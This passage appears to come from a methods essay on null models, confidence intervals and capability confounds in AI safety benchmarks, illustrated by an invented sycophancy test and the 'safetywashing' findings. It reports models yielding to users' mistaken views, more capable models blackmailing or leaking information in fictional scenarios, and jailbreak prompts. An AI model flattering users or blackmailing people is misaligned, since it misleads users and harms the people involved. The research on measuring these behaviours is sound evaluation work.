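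Someone other than the author of the nulls should choose the planted cue. Otherwise the trial will favour nulls designed to find that kind of cue. Molina and Stone make a similar complaint about the error rates of ecological nulls.

Weak cues are harder to find. If a cue reveals the answer in only 50 of the 500 items, a rule that uses the cue and answers the rest at random averages 55%, which the evaluator could easily mistake for luck.

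### Reporting the gap

The model gets 390 of the 500 items right, or 78%. To put an interval around each adjusted score, the evaluator draws 50 topics at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the model's and the null's scores on that draw. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the adjusted scores as the interval. Both scores use the same draw because some topics may be hard for both the model and the null.

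| Null model | Null score | Model's adjusted score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or position | 50% | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Always disagree | 60% | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Surface features | 63% | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Partial input | 66% | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.49 |

The evaluator draws topics rather than single items because a model that gets one vaccine question wrong is more likely to get another wrong. The intervals in the table assume a correlation of 0.05 between items on the same topic. Even this small correlation makes them about 20% wider than with 500 unrelated items.

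All four intervals are above zero, so the model must have used something that these nulls lack. The intervals don't show that this was resistance to pressure.

### Detecting a 5-point gap

The evaluator should work out the number of items before writing them. Both the model and the null answer every item, so only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap between their scores. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real gap 80% of the time, the number needed is roughly

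items = 7.84 × (share of items that exactly one gets right − gap²) / gap²

In the example, only the model is right on 120 items and only the partial-input classifier is right on 60, so exactly one of them is right on 36% of items. Detecting a 5-point gap then requires 7.84 × (0.36 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 1,120 items. The evaluator would need about 620 items if that share were 20% and about 1,560 if it were 50%.

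These figures assume unrelated items. With ten items per topic and a correlation of 0.05 between items on the same topic, the evaluator needs 45% more items, or about 1,600 on 160 topics. The planned 500 would detect a real 5-point gap only about a third of the time. Adding topics also helps more than adding items to existing ones. A 1,000-item test is as precise as about 690 unrelated items if it has 100 topics, but only about 510 if it has 50.

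Gotelli and Ulrich warn that with enough data, researchers will always reject a null model unless that model generated the data. On a test with 100,000 items, a gap of half a point would be statistically significant, but a developer would learn very little from it.

### Capability as a null

A more capable model knows more facts and follows instructions better, so it may score higher on a safety test without being safer in the intended sense. General capability is the most demanding null for an alignment evaluation because it leaves out only the trait the evaluation is meant to measure.

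Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They scored each model's capability using the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

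| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (original multiple choice) | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a model | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
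| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability benchmarks. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

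How strongly an evaluation's scores correlate with accuracy can depend on the metric as well as the items. Ren and colleagues used two metrics to score the same models on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

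A high correlation doesn't prove that capability produced the safety scores, because companies that can afford to train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

The strongest objection is that capability may be part of the trait. A model can't avoid harm it doesn't recognise or tell the truth about what it doesn't know. Removing everything that rises with capability would therefore remove some of the honesty too, which is the Narcissus effect again. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks that track capability may test moral knowledge, while those that don't may test how models tend to behave, but they caution against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

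In the invented test, the evaluator can address the objection by having the model answer the same 500 questions again without the user's message and comparing the two sets of answers.

| | Correct without the user's view | Correct with the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| User mistaken (300 items) | 240 (80%) | 216 (72%) |
| User right (200 items) | 160 (80%) | 174 (87%) |
| Total | 400 (80%) | 390 (78%) |

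The model's 78% beats every trivial baseline, but it is slightly lower than the model's score when no user states a view, so knowledge alone is enough to explain it. The effect the evaluator was looking for is also hard to see in the total, because the model moves towards the user's view in both rows and the changes largely cancel out.

An adjusted score would be misleading here. Against a null of 80%, the model scores (78 − 80) / (100 − 80), or −0.10, but a model that gave the same answers with or without the user's view would score only zero. A better measure is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Suppose it does so on 36 of the 240 items where the user is mistaken, or 15%. Some of those changes will be random, so the evaluator also repeats the questions without any user's view. If 5% of the correct answers change on the repeat, the user's message accounts for roughly 10 of the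 15 percentage points.

Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure accounts for what the model knows, but it works only when the evaluator can remove the pressure without changing the question. For most other traits, the evaluator has to compare different models.

Those comparisons are less stable than Ren and colleagues' table might suggest. Wang and colleagues used the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, to measure capability for models released in 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. The latter correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. Among 40 models the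 correlation was −0.16, and the change could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether safety tests still correlated after removing the part of the scores that their capability measure could predict. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety training. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence about that behaviour and not about safety in general.

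Their adjustment also doesn't remove all of capability's effect on the scores. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried the tasks and failed.

### How often do benchmark makers report baselines?

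Reviews of benchmark practice suggest that few evaluations are checked this thoroughly. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each of 46 criteria. The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.62, and 14 of the 24 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks with a checklist whose reporting items include statistical significance and baselines, and none of the ten met every reporting item.

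In their 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% came with some evidence that they measure what they are meant to. They recommend that benchmark makers justify the number of items and separately test any other skills the items require, such as following a strict format. They do not state in the main text how many benchmarks report a trivial baseline.

Safety benchmarks seem to be no exception. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in 2026 and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, typically without confidence intervals. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty somewhere, they usually did so in a disclaimer.

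Checklists may not fix this if they require only the weakest null. One *BetterBench* criterion is whether a benchmark reports the level of random performance. The invented test could meet this criterion by reporting 50%, even though a classifier that counts words gets 66% without access to the question or the user's view.
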